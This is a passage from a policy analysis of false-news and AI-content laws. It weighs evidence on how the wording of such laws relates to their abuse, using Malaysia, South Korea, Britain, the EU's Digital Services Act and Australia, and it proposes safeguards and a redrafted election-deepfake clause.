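The main problem with the claim about recurrence is that researchers and press-freedom groups mostly study laws that have caused trouble. A feature could be common in abused laws and just as common in laws that nobody abuses. Prison terms, for example, appear in 59% of the instruments in the Singapore dataset, so finding them in abused laws isn't surprising. While Italy's ban on false news that disturbs public order is loosely worded, Zimbabwe's chief justice knew of no successful prosecution under it after 1968. But Turkey and Russia have jailed critics under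 laws with strict-sounding conditions on intent or knowledge.

The second claim is even harder to defend, because a government that plans to jail its critics will choose wording that allows it. Abuse and broad wording would then occur together even if the wording made no difference. Suppose there are 100 laws, half broad and half narrow, and that officials abuse 80% of the laws where courts obey the government and 10% where courts are independent, whatever the wording.

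| | Broad laws | Broad laws abused | Narrow laws | Narrow laws abused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts that obey the government | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Independent courts | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 33 (66%) | 50 | 12 (24%) |

In this invented example, broad wording has no effect on the risk of abuse. In the bottom row, it appears to nearly triple the risk only because the broad laws happen to be in countries with weak courts.

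A problem for the third claim is that officials usually have other laws to use. Iran's government withdrew a bill on false news in July 2025, but the authorities already jail journalists for false information under older defamation laws. Nigeria narrowed its false-news offence, but journalists there still face accusations of cyberstalking. Amending one provision does little to protect a reporter if police can still arrest her under another.

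### What the Singapore dataset measures

Abbas and colleagues have the best figures on how these laws relate to the countries that pass them. They score each instrument from 0 to 20 on a Composite Power Index. An instrument gets one point for a power to order corrections, two for removal, three for fines and five for imprisonment. The remaining points depend on what the instrument covers. They compare these scores with ratings of how free and well governed each jurisdiction is.

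In the table, r is a correlation, which runs from -1 to 1. A negative r means that jurisdictions with better ratings tend to grant fewer powers, and an r near zero means that ratings and powers are hardly related. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other.

| What they compared | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Power index and freedom score, 132 jurisdictions | r = -0.35 | Freer places grant somewhat fewer powers; about 12% of the variation |
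| Power index and rule of law, by jurisdiction | r = -0.19 | A weak pattern; about 4% of the variation |
| Power index and rule of law, as given elsewhere in their report | r = -0.26 | Still weak; about 7% of the variation |
| Median rule-of-law score with and without correction powers | -0.38 and 0.05 | Places with correction powers typically score lower |
| Median rule-of-law score with and without removal powers | -0.16 and -0.13 | Almost no difference |
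| Laws that expressly allow an appeal or judicial review | 70% of those with a power to rule on truth, 40% of the rest | Laws with the riskier power mention review more often |

The freedom scores come from Freedom House, an American research group. With 132 jurisdictions, a correlation of -0.35 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it leaves about 88% of the variation unexplained. The two measures also overlap, because Freedom House marks countries down for restricting the press and private speech, so a harsh speech law can lower the freedom score directly.

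Abbas and colleagues don't explain why they give two correlations for the rule of law. One, -0.19, uses only the highest-scoring instrument in each jurisdiction, and the other may count instruments separately. Both are weak, so which one is used makes little difference here.

The rule-of-law scores come from the World Bank and run from roughly -2.5 to 2.5, so the gap of 0.43 between places with and without correction powers is modest. The gap is similar for powers to rule on truth. Oddly, there is almost no gap for removal, the harsher power. This may be because many democracies require platforms to remove child abuse material or intimate images, while fewer let officials order corrections. Some places also score far from the median for their group. Singapore, which has the best-known correction law, scores near the top of the scale.

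Of the 97 instruments with a power to rule on truth, 68 provide for review, compared with 96 of the 240 without such a power. Legislators may add an appeal because they know the power is dangerous, or they may just write longer laws that spell out both powers and appeals. Either way, an appeal clause doesn't show that a law is safe. POFMA has one, but its correction directions normally stay in force while the appeal is heard. Even when an act has no appeal clause, people can often challenge an official's decision under general administrative law.

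These figures don't show that any drafting feature predicts abuse, because the index measures the powers a law grants, not how officials use them. It also leaves out much of the wording that critics object to. For example, a law that jails people for knowingly inventing a polling date gets the same five points for imprisonment as one that jails anyone who causes "alarm".

No published study appears to have tested across many countries whether particular wording is linked to later abuse. CIMA showed that the numbers of false-news laws and jailed journalists rose over the same years, but this doesn't connect any particular wording to an arrest. Abbas and colleagues plan to start recording prosecutions, penalties and court rulings, but someone would also need to record whom officials charged and over what, in both ordinary and political cases. Researchers would then need to compare broad and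 narrow laws in countries with similar courts, or compare the same country before and after an amendment.

### Malaysia's text under three governments

Until someone does that study, the best evidence comes from countries where either the law's wording or the government changed while the other stayed roughly the same. In Malaysia, three successive governments had almost the same legal text available to them.

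Prime Minister Najib Razak's government passed the Anti-Fake News Act in 2018. It took effect on 11 April, less than a month before a general election, according to ARTICLE 19's *Malaysia*. Its definition of fake news covered news, information, data and reports that were "wholly or partly false", as the lawyer Syahredzan Johan explains in *All must unite to combat online falsehoods* (2019). These could be in any form capable of suggesting words or ideas, so the definition could include a cartoon or a song.

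Officials used the act almost immediately. A court jailed a Danish man who had posted a video accusing the police of responding slowly to a shooting. Police also investigated the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, over his claim that someone had sabotaged his plane. About a week later he won the election and became prime minister.

Mahathir's coalition tried to repeal the act in 2018, but the opposition still controlled the senate and blocked the bill, according to The Express Tribune's *Malaysia parliament scraps law penalising fake news* (2019). The lower house voted for repeal again in October 2019, and the senate agreed that December, as The Star's *Anti-Fake News Act scrapped* (2019) reported. The act therefore stayed in force for about 19 months under a government that wanted to repeal it, and the Danish man's conviction remained the only one.

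The act's text hadn't changed in those months, so the change of government is the obvious explanation for why convictions stopped. But the comparison is imperfect, because Najib's government had the act for only four weeks, too short a time to show how it would have used the act in the long run. Mahathir's coalition had also promised to repeal the act, so using it would have been embarrassing.

Mahathir's government also had other laws. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, parliament explained that existing laws such as the Penal Code would cover fake news after the repeal. *Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act*, an article written before the repeal succeeded, describes the act as one of many Malaysian laws that restrict speech and argues that meaningful reform would have to go much further.

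The coalition fell in 2020. Its successor declared a state of emergency over COVID-19 in January 2021, with parliament suspended, and issued an ordinance on fake news that March. ARTICLE 19's *Malaysia* (2021), a legal analysis, found that the ordinance repeated key provisions of the repealed act almost word for word. It was narrower in one respect, because it covered only falsehoods about COVID-19 or the emergency that were likely to cause fear or alarm. But it gave officials more power over the people they accused:

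- Police could arrest someone without a warrant.
- Officials could have content taken down without giving the author a real chance to respond.
- Ordinary rules of evidence that protect defendants no longer applied in full.
- The government could make companies decrypt users' data and hand it over.

Human Rights Watch's *Malaysia* (2021) warned that the ordinance's ill-defined terms made it "ripe for abuse". By June, police had opened at least 21 investigations, and prosecutors had charged two people, a housewife and a tutor, over claims about COVID-19 and vaccination. One investigation was about a Facebook post that might cause "public anxiety and unease" over the government's pandemic measures, which suggests the post criticised them. Without details of the other investigations, it is unclear whether most were about critics or about people discouraging vaccination.

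That May, a deputy minister deleted a tweet after people accused him of spreading a COVID-19 conspiracy theory. It would be useful to know whether police treated him the way they treated the housewife and the tutor.

The emergency ended in August 2021, and the ordinance didn't last much longer. Repealing the 2018 act had kept this text out of Malaysian law for about 15 months. That benefit was small compared with the effort, as repeal took two attempts and more than a year. The next government then restored much of the text without a vote in parliament.

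### South Korea's law on false and manipulated information

South Korea is a more hopeful test because its courts are independent and have already struck down one vague offence about false communication. Its new law amends the Information and Communications Network Act. A lawmaker from President Lee Jae Myung's Democratic Party proposed it in October 2025, and the National Assembly passed it on 24 December, according to Digital Today's *Draft enforcement decree for false manipulated information law released*. It took effect on 7 July 2026.

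The Korean amendment's definition is about as broad as Malaysia's. Jung (2026), in *[Q&A] Korea's 'fake news' law is in force*, explains that it covers content that is wholly or partly untrue, or that has been altered so that people mistake it for fact. But Malaysia's act provided for prison sentences, while the Korean amendment mainly uses civil claims, fines and duties on platforms, and different people decide each of these.

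| What can happen | Main conditions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Damages of up to five times the proven loss | A news outlet or large channel spread illegal false information on purpose, to cause harm or make a profit | A court |
| A fine of up to 1 billion won (about US$656,000) | Someone distributed the information more than twice after a court had confirmed it was false | The media regulator |
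| Removal of a post or suspension of an account | Someone reported the content, and it broke the platform's own policies | The platform, sometimes relying on an outside fact-checker |

A YouTuber counts as a large channel if she has posted at least three videos in three months, earns money from them, and has 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 views. Reports in the public interest are exempt from fivefold damages if the outlet reasonably believed they were true. A reporter with two credible sources who wrote that a minister took a bribe should therefore be safe from those damages even if the story was wrong, but she might have to establish that in court. The Journalists Association of Korea said the prospect of repeated claims was enough to have a chilling effect (Kim, 2026, *South Korean law targeting ‘fake news’ takes effect*).

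Independent courts offer much less protection to an ordinary user whose post a platform removes. Before the law took effect, the regulator argued that there was no risk of state censorship because private companies would decide what counts as false. Critics quoted in International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2025) objected that the law moved this decision from courts to platforms and regulators, and encouraged platforms to remove lawful posts. The Indian takedown system shows why they might be right, although Korean platforms must give the author reasons and six months to object.

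There is little record of enforcement so far. The day after the law took effect, the regulator named eight platforms that had to comply: Naver, Kakao, Nate, DC Inside, Google, Meta, X and TikTok, according to Park (2026), in *Google, Meta, TikTok named under 'fake news' law*. In late October, more than 100 days after the law took effect, the Korean news agency Newspim found that people were still confused about whom the higher damages applied to. Law firms were preparing for cases, but few media companies were asking for advice, according to 김 (2026), in *[7·7법 점검] ② 최대 5배 가중 손해배상…로펌은 대비, 언론사 자문은 '잠잠'*.

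A few quiet months don't show that politicians will leave journalists alone, because a damages claim can easily take a year to get through the courts. Media companies may be unworried, or they may already be avoiding the stories that would need a lawyer.

### Britain's false communications offence

Britain's offence is narrower than South Korea's definition but carries a prison sentence. Section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime in England and Wales to send a message containing information the sender knows is false, if the sender intends it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience and has no reasonable excuse. The law exempts recognised news publishers and licensed broadcasters.

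The offence replaced an older one about false messages sent to cause "annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety", a phrase that Hong Kong's ordinance still uses. The new wording sets a stricter test, though it doesn't define non-trivial psychological harm. A blogger who spreads a false story to upset a minister's supporters might be guilty, while a newspaper that did the same would be exempt.

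The best-known cases come from the riots of August 2024. After a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, people spread a false rumour that the attacker was an asylum seeker, and crowds attacked a mosque and hotels housing asylum seekers. A man in Derby livestreamed himself on TikTok pretending to run for his life from rioters. He pleaded guilty to the offence, and a court jailed him for three months. He clearly knew nobody was chasing him, and the video could have caused panic that week, although some people will think three months is harsh for a stunt.

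In the other case, police arrested a businesswoman who had posted a false name for the Southport attacker, along with a warning of what would happen if it was true. They held her for about 36 hours and dropped the case four weeks later for lack of evidence. It would have been hard to prove that she knew the name was false, because she had apparently copied it from someone else's post.

The requirement of knowledge probably saved her from a conviction, but she still spent a day and a half in custody, just as Daniel Ojukwu was arrested despite Nigeria's stricter offence. Two cases from one extraordinary week can't show how British police generally use the offence. But her case suggests that wording about intent can affect the outcome of a case in a country with independent institutions, even if it doesn't prevent the arrest.

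### How much the wording can do

These comparisons suggest that the wording of a law matters somewhat, but that the government using it probably matters more. Malaysian officials used the same text very differently depending on who was in power. Russian courts have made the requirement that a speaker knew a statement was false almost meaningless by treating the Defence Ministry's account as the truth.

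Wording matters most where the people who apply it are at least partly independent. A judge who is willing to acquit a critic needs something in the law to base the acquittal on. Judges in Kenya, Zimbabwe and South Korea also struck down offences, citing their vagueness. Where judges do what the government wants, a better definition gives the defence a stronger argument but doesn't change the defendant's sentence.

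Some kinds of wording also depend less on a good judge than others. The word "knowingly" protects a speaker only once someone examines the evidence about what the speaker knew. A rule that police can't arrest anyone without a warrant, or that only the injured person may file a complaint, applies much earlier in the case. Police can break such rules, as they may have done in Bangladesh in 2026 under the latest of its rewritten laws, but a breach is easy to see. People outside the court can check whether there was a warrant more easily than whether a judge honestly believed that a reporter meant to spread panic.

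This is also a reason to doubt that critics should focus mainly on how a law defines a falsehood. Malaysia's ordinance defined it more narrowly than the act it copied, but it also added powers that arguably left the accused worse off.

### Judging a law by its next user

Governments tend to defend these laws by promising to use them well. Turkish journalists heard such a promise in 2022, and the Indian government's lawyers made one when defending the fact-check unit. These promises don't bind later governments, so a legislature should ask what the politicians it trusts least could do with each power. The American Federalists apparently did this when they set their Sedition Act to expire.

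South Korea's recent history shows that this isn't far-fetched, even in a democracy. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and his decree banned "fake news" along with political activity. Parliament overturned martial law within hours. A year later, the party that had resisted him passed its own law on false information, partly because Yoon and his supporters had spread baseless claims of election fraud on YouTube. The conservative opposition boycotted the vote, and its leaders wore black masks in protest the day before the law took effect, but they will inherit the law if they win the next election.

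One of two good objections to judging laws this way is that a hostile government can write its own law, as Malaysia's did in 2021. Careful drafting is less useful as a result, but it still helps, because a new law usually takes time, needs votes and attracts attention. Malaysia's government avoided parliament only because it had declared an emergency. A government that inherits a broad law can start making arrests under it on its first day in office.

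The other objection is that almost any law looks dangerous if we imagine the worst person using it. A corrupt government can jail its critics for tax evasion, but that isn't a reason to abolish taxes. Narrow laws also let some harmful people go free. The false name for the Southport attacker was dangerous, and a law that covered careless falsehoods might have deterred people from repeating it. The extra power a law would give a bad government has to be weighed against the harm it would prevent under a decent one. On that comparison, a general ban on partly false statements is much harder to justify than tax laws. A state can't function without taxes, whereas fraud, incitement and election offences already cover many of the worst lies.

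The South Korean amendment would limit a later government in some ways but not others. A later president couldn't easily use it to fine a newspaper over a new story, because the fine requires an earlier court finding. But it also lets the media regulator demand the removal of hate speech, and a platform that defies the regulator's orders without good reason can face criminal penalties. DW (2026) reports warnings about government-appointed screening panels. Platforms may also rely on fact-checkers that receive government support. The regulator says it doesn't interfere in their work, but a later government could threaten to withdraw support from a fact-checker whose findings it disliked.

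## Which safeguards AI content rules need

Most safeguards address only one kind of abuse, and determined officials can usually get around them. The table compares ten safeguards that legislators could write into an AI content rule.

| Safeguard | Failure it answers | Evidence | Way round it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow protected interests that exclude the government's reputation | Officials treat criticism as a harm | Courts in Canada, South Korea and Zimbabwe struck down offences with vaguely defined harms | Call the criticism a threat to security | Some harmful lies fall outside the law |
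| Proof of knowledge and serious harm | Police charge people for honest mistakes | Probably spared a British woman a trial, but did little for Russian defendants | Treat the official account as the truth | People who spread lies carelessly go free |
| A court or independent body decides first | Ministers rule on claims about themselves | Taiwanese judges apparently imposed no penalty in most of the cases police referred in 2019 and 2020 | Appoint loyal judges | Hours or days of delay |
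| Notice and reasons to the author | Authors can't contest an order they don't understand | Many Indian users never learned why their posts disappeared | Send everyone the same vague reasons | Staff time, and a warning to real fraudsters |
| Fast appeal with restoration | Speakers win too late | A Singaporean party won part of its case over a year after the election | Issue a new order on new grounds | Judges on call, and some harmful posts return |
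| Penalties for wrongful orders | Officials lose nothing by ordering too much | Very little | Never enforce the penalties | Officials hesitate over real scams |
| Public register of orders | Outsiders can't check for selective use | Singapore's published orders let a newspaper count the recipients | Make informal requests instead | Can draw attention to harmful posts |
| Express protection of satire and reporting | Officials treat jokes and journalism as lies | A US court read Minnesota's law as exempting labelled parody | Argue that the joke wasn't obvious | Propagandists claim to be joking |
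| Equal application to officials | The government's own falsehoods go unpunished | French opposition politicians could challenge a minister's tweet in court | Rely on loyal prosecutors | More cases, including political stunts |
| Expiry dates | Powers outlast the emergency that justified them | The American Sedition Act lapsed on schedule | Renew the law without debate | Protection can lapse by accident |

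Much of this evidence shows what went wrong without a safeguard, which doesn't prove that adding it would have helped. Several safeguards also depend on fair judges. A register of government orders and an expiry date for the law depend less on judges, because journalists can see whether the government has published its orders and whether the law is still in force.

### Expiry dates

Abbas and colleagues report that expiry dates and compulsory reviews are rare outside COVID-19 measures. Many pandemic measures lapsed on a fixed date, and they make up much of the dataset's 34 withdrawn, repealed or invalidated instruments. That total is therefore a poor guide to how many laws legislatures or courts have rejected as abusive.

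Legislators can limit how long an order lasts, when a rule applies or how long the law itself stays in force. If an order lapses after 24 hours unless a judge confirms it, the government, rather than the speaker, has to go to court. A rule that applies only before elections, like those in France and New South Wales, gives officials no power over political speech for the rest of the term.

An expiry date for the whole law works best if nobody can predict who will be in power when it comes up for renewal. The Federalists did the opposite in 1798, when they set their Sedition Act to expire at the end of President Adams's term. If a law instead lapses a year after the next general election, the lawmakers who pass it have to consider that their opponents may decide whether to keep it.

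Renewal can become a formality. To make renewal harder, the law could lapse automatically unless the government publishes a full enforcement record before the vote. Open cases should also end when the law lapses. Bangladesh repealed its Digital Security Act in 2023, but people charged under it still faced prosecution for another two years.

Expiry dates suit rules on political speech better than rules on intimate deepfakes. A woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video shouldn't lose her protection because parliament missed a renewal deadline, and a government can't easily use a narrow rule about such images against its critics.

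### When officials overreach or lie

There is hardly any evidence on how penalties for wrongful orders work, though they seem an obvious remedy for over-removal. Their size would matter a lot. If 1% of the nearly 195,000 orders that Indian officials sent in five months of 2026 were unlawful and the government owed each author $500, it would pay less than $1 million, a trivial amount for a large state.

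Making officials pay personally for wrongful orders would be a stronger deterrent, but it could also make them hesitate to act against a real scam. A middle course is to suspend an official's power to issue orders if courts overturn too many of them. This only works if authors are notified of orders against their content, told the reasons, and able to afford an appeal.

Officials also spread falsehoods themselves. Irene Khan, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, gave an example in *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* (2021), a report to the Human Rights Council. A group called the "Tatmadaw true news information team", named after Myanmar's military, posted doctored and mislabelled photographs about the Rohingya crisis. Facebook blocked its accounts in August 2018.

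In October 2025, four international rapporteurs on free expression wrote in the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* that officials must not use AI to spread disinformation, especially to vilify journalists or political opponents. The declaration isn't binding, and even if a national law repeated it, the police would be unlikely to charge their own minister. An opposition politician therefore needs to be able to take a complaint about a minister's deepfake directly to a judge.

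### Redrafting a bad clause

Suppose a government is worried about fake voting information and proposes this clause:

> Anyone who creates or shares misleading AI-generated content that may cause public alarm or reduce confidence in public institutions commits an offence and may be imprisoned for up to three years. The Minister may order a platform to remove such content within three hours.

Legislators could repair it as follows:

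1. Replace "public alarm" and "confidence in public institutions" with "stopping eligible people from voting". Losing a vote is a serious harm, and the government's reputation no longer counts.
2. Replace "misleading" with "a false statement of fact about when, where or how to vote, or who may vote". Anyone can check such a statement against the published voting arrangements.
3. Delete "AI-generated". A notice that someone typed by hand can mislead the same voters, and the police no longer have to prove how anyone made it.
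4. Punish only people who know the statement is false and intend to stop others from voting. Replace prison with a fine, and require a judge's warrant for any arrest.
5. Let the electoral commission order a platform to attach the correct details within an hour, whatever the author knew. The order lapses after 24 hours unless a judge confirms it, and the commission can't issue it again.
6. Let only a judge order removal, within six hours of a request from the commission, a candidate or a voter. The same procedure applies to posts by ministers.
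7. Send the author the order and the reasons at once, and offer a hearing within a day. If the author wins, the platform restores the post and the commission pays compensation. Every order goes on a public register.
8. Exempt news reports about false notices, and satire that a reasonable voter wouldn't take as instructions.
9. Apply the rule only on polling day and in the 30 days before it. The law lapses a year after the next general election unless parliament renews it.

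One hypothetical post is an AI video of the interior minister auctioning ballot boxes to his party's donors. Another is an AI-made image of an official notice claiming that the polling station at Hill Road School has flooded and moved to a hall 12 kilometres away. The notice appears at 7 p.m. the night before the election, and the commission spots it immediately.

| Case | Original clause | Redraft |
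|---|---|---|
| Satirical video | The minister can have it removed, and its maker risks three years in prison | Not covered, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote |
| Fake notice | Gone by 10 p.m., if the minister orders it | Correct address attached by 8 p.m. and notice removed by about 1 a.m., if a judge agrees; its maker risks a fine |
| A voter who shares the notice and believes it | Risks three years in prison | No penalty, but the platform attaches the correct address |

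The redraft leaves the notice online for about three hours longer, but it can reduce the number of views without a correction. Suppose the notice had 1,000 views at 7 p.m. and the total doubled every hour. Under the original clause, it would have 8,000 views by 10 p.m., all without a correction. Under the redraft, it would have 64,000 views by 1 a.m., but only the first 2,000 would lack the correct address.

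In this example, the redraft therefore does better if most people read and believe the correction, and worse if they ignore it. The one-hour deadline is reasonable only because a platform employee can check an address against an official list in minutes. Neither version would do much about copies in encrypted chat groups.

The satirical video would be harder to judge if the minister also announced that his supporters vote on Tuesday and everyone else on Wednesday. Americans have told versions of this joke for years, but some similar posts mislead people. In 2016, Douglass Mackey posted images that looked like Hillary Clinton advertisements and told her supporters to vote by text message. People responded by text from at least 4,900 phone numbers.

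A jury convicted Mackey under an 1870 law against conspiracies to violate people's rights. An appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he joined a conspiracy. Under the redraft, prosecutors wouldn't have to prove a conspiracy, and they could easily show that he knew nobody could vote by text. The jury would mainly have to decide whether he meant to stop people from voting or was joking, and some juries would get that wrong.

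A hostile government could still abuse the redraft if it controlled the electoral commission. Suppose the opposition accurately warns that officials have closed a polling station. The commission could attach a false "correction" to the warning for a day, which might be long enough to affect the vote. But the government couldn't use this law against the video or a report on hospital deaths.

### The case against a general offence of falsehood

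Many free-expression experts would object to starting from the government's clause. The OSCE's *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and “Fake News”, Disinformation and Propaganda* (2017), adopted by rapporteurs from the UN, Europe, the Americas and Africa, says the right to share information isn't limited to "correct" statements. It calls for abolishing general bans based on vague ideas such as "false news".

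One reason for this position is that people often have to speak before they can be sure. If a nurse risks prosecution for being wrong about deaths in her hospital, she will probably wait for proof that only the ministry has. Khan's report also rests on the principle that falsehood alone doesn't justify a ban.

A general offence may also add little to existing laws on fraud and other specific harms. Khan noted that courts in Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe had struck down broader colonial-era false-news offences. She recommended that governments publish more official data instead. A ministry accused of hiding deaths could release its figures and explain how it counts them, which would help the public whether or not the accusation was true.

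The rapporteurs would also restrict legal pressure on platforms to remove posts. Under the 2017 declaration, a platform that hasn't intervened in a post should be liable for it only if it refuses a removal order from a court or another independent, impartial body that follows due process. India's takedown system wouldn't meet this standard, because police officers and ministries send the orders.

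Khan did accept that election laws can ban falsehoods about the integrity of an election if the ban is narrow, time-limited and leaves room for political debate. However, she would reserve criminal law for the worst cases of incitement to violence, hatred or discrimination. The redraft would probably need a civil penalty instead of a criminal fine to follow her advice fully.

The 2025 declaration applies the same three-part test to restrictions on AI content, and adds that these restrictions must not suppress legitimate satire or political commentary. The rapporteurs also ask states to legislate against AI-generated violence towards women and minorities online.

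Governments have endorsed a weaker version of this position. The UN Human Rights Council's *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2026), a draft resolution, warns against using vague and overly broad criminal laws as a pretext for censorship but doesn't call for abolishing them. It also encourages states to develop watermarks and labels, and requests a UN study of AI's role in spreading disinformation.

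The council adopted the resolution by consensus on 6 July 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* (2026). South Korea was a sponsor, and its own law on false information took effect the next day. That law isn't mainly criminal, so it doesn't directly contradict the warning, but the timing suggests that a government can support the resolution and still keep a broad definition of falsehood.

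The main difficulty is how to handle deliberate lies that no existing law covers well, like Mackey's. Supporters of the rapporteurs' position can answer that parliament should pass a specific law against each such lie. This is a good answer for fake polling notices, which legislators can easily foresee, but less satisfying for a new kind of deception that causes harm before parliament has considered it.

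### The case for letting officials act first

Some false content causes harm before a court can act. A fake evacuation order can send people towards a wildfire, and a false polling address does its damage before the polls close. Officials may also know the truth better than a judge does. The electoral commission chose the polling stations, so it can identify a false address without a hearing.

Supporters of fast executive action can also argue that wrongly leaving the fake notice up does more harm than wrongly restricting a post for a day. The commission can restore the post and apologise, but people who went to the wrong hall can't vote the following week. Too many safeguards can also leave a law unused, which may partly explain why no Taiwanese candidate had requested a deepfake removal by May 2026.

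But the effects of a one-day restriction can be hard to reverse. An order issued on the eve of an election to block a true story about the prime minister's bribes would help him even if a judge overturned it the next evening.

Fast executive action is therefore easiest to justify when someone can check the claim within minutes against a source that predates the dispute, such as a published list of polling stations, and when the officials deciding are not the people the post criticises. A wrong polling address meets both conditions if the electoral commission is independent, but a claim that the health ministry is hiding deaths meets neither if the ministry decides.

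Governments tend to ask for fast action in many more cases than these. Singapore's ministers, for example, have often taken so long to issue a correction that a judge could have ruled first.

### The EU's duties on platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act mostly regulates how platforms work rather than individual posts. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, civic discourse, public security, public health, children and fundamental rights.

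They then have to take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks, such as changing how their algorithms recommend posts. They also have to pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

A false story often does damage because fake accounts or an algorithm pushed it to millions of people, and a regulator can address that spread without deciding whether the story is true. Regulating how posts spread can also affect billions of them, while a court can rule on only a few.

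The act also includes some of the safeguards in the table. A platform that removes or demotes a post has to give the author reasons and a free way to complain, and the author can then take the dispute to an outside body. Platforms also send their reasons to a public database, but it covers only their own decisions and not formal government orders. A register that included those orders would better expose political abuse.

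The commission issued its first fine under the act on 5 December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describe the three breaches:

- X's paid blue checkmark deceived users. The act doesn't require platforms to verify anyone, as the Polish regulator explains in UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), but X sold a badge of verification without confirming who the account holder was.
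- X's public archive of advertisements was unreliable and not transparent enough for outsiders to study.
- X put obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted data that the act entitles them to.

The commission found these breaches without having to judge whether any post was true. X had 60 working days to propose changes to the checkmark and 90 to fix the other two breaches. The commission accepted corrective measures from X in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still challenging the decision in court, and the US government has said it will join the challenge (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

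The case took almost two years from the start of formal proceedings. A procedure this slow can't stop a fake polling notice on the night before a vote, so duties on platforms' systems can't replace a narrow rule for urgent cases.

Abbas and colleagues found no law of this type in their dataset that a court had struck down, whereas laws that let officials rule on truth had lost in India and Mongolia. This is encouraging, but most of the platform laws are recent and courts have had little time to consider them, so X's case will be an early test.

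### Why Australia dropped its bill

Australia tried to combine duties on platforms with a definition of misinformation. Its September 2024 bill would have required platforms to assess and report on the risk of misinformation. The media regulator could have approved industry codes and imposed binding standards if those codes failed, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover. The regulator couldn't have ordered platforms to remove an individual post merely because it was false.

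The bill covered content that was "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive" and reasonably likely to contribute to serious harm. The listed harms included damage to elections, public health and confidence in the banking system. The bill exempted satire and professional news. An earlier draft had also exempted government-authorised content, but ministers removed the exemption after criticism that it would hold citizens to a stricter standard than the state.

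The lower house passed the bill, but the government abandoned it on 24 November 2024 because it couldn't get a majority in the Senate. The conservative opposition called the bill censorship, while the Greens objected that it left too much to technology companies and exempted powerful media owners. Abbas and colleagues attribute the bill's failure to sustained political opposition and concerns about free expression.

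The free-speech concern had some basis even though the regulator couldn't order platforms to remove individual posts. To show that it was reducing misinformation, a platform would have had to decide which posts were misinformation. A doctor who questioned the government's vaccine schedule could have lost much of her audience without any official ruling on her claim.

### Whether "systemic risk" can hide pressure on lawful speech

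The EU act doesn't require platforms to remove lawful falsehoods, but its preamble says they should consider how people use their services to spread disinformation, which is often lawful. The act's terms "civic discourse" and "public security" are about as open-ended as "public order" in many anti-falsehood laws. A regulator could use either term to pressure a platform over criticism of the government.

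A regulator worried about false claims of election fraud could ask a platform to limit how fast new accounts can send the same message to thousands of people. Or it could ask the platform to show fewer posts containing the words "election fraud". Both are changes to the platform's systems, but the second would also hide an opposition party's accurate evidence of fraud.

One way to tell such requests apart is by how the regulator would measure success. If it counts fake accounts or automated messages, a critic can keep her audience by posting honestly under her own account. But when the regulator counts posts that express a particular view, the platform can satisfy it only by hiding that view.

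Most of the known enforcement passes this test. None of the three breaches in X's fine concerned anyone's opinions. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for a group that campaigns against online hate, reports that enforcement in that period centred on children's safety and addictive design. But the commission was also investigating how X dealt with illegal content and information manipulation, and the fine didn't settle that part of the case. How the commission handles it will show more about the risk to lawful speech.

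Informal pressure is a greater concern. After riots in France in July 2023, Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner in charge of the act, said in a radio interview that platforms would have to immediately delete calls to revolt. In August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, Breton wrote to Musk about the risk of amplifying harmful content and mentioned the open proceedings against X. The commission said it hadn't agreed to the letter's timing or wording. X still broadcast the interview, but a smaller company might have been more cautious.

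Khan warned in 2021, when the act was still a draft, that its risk duties would depend on clear, narrow wording and an independent regulator. The commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, is not fully independent in this sense because it is also the EU's executive. A national government that copied the act could give the same powers to a ministry. Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko include this risk of copying without safeguards in their ranking. Khan gave the example of Germany's 2018 law on illegal content online, which other states cited to justify removing "fake news" even though the German law didn't ban disinformation.

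Governments can also press for weaker enforcement. Khan's final report, dated 11 June 2026, examined how states and technology companies together shape what people can say (CADE, *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*, 2026). Dawn's *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’* reported that when she presented it, she criticised the United States for using tariffs and sanctions to discourage other countries from regulating its platforms and AI companies. If regulators drop a case to settle a trade dispute, users lose protections for reasons that have nothing to do with free speech.

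A law on systemic risk could limit both kinds of pressure by forbidding the regulator to ask for action against a lawful post or viewpoint and requiring it to publish its correspondence with platforms, except for trade secrets and personal data. People could object to Breton's letter to Musk because he posted it on X, but they might never have known about it if he had made the same point by phone.
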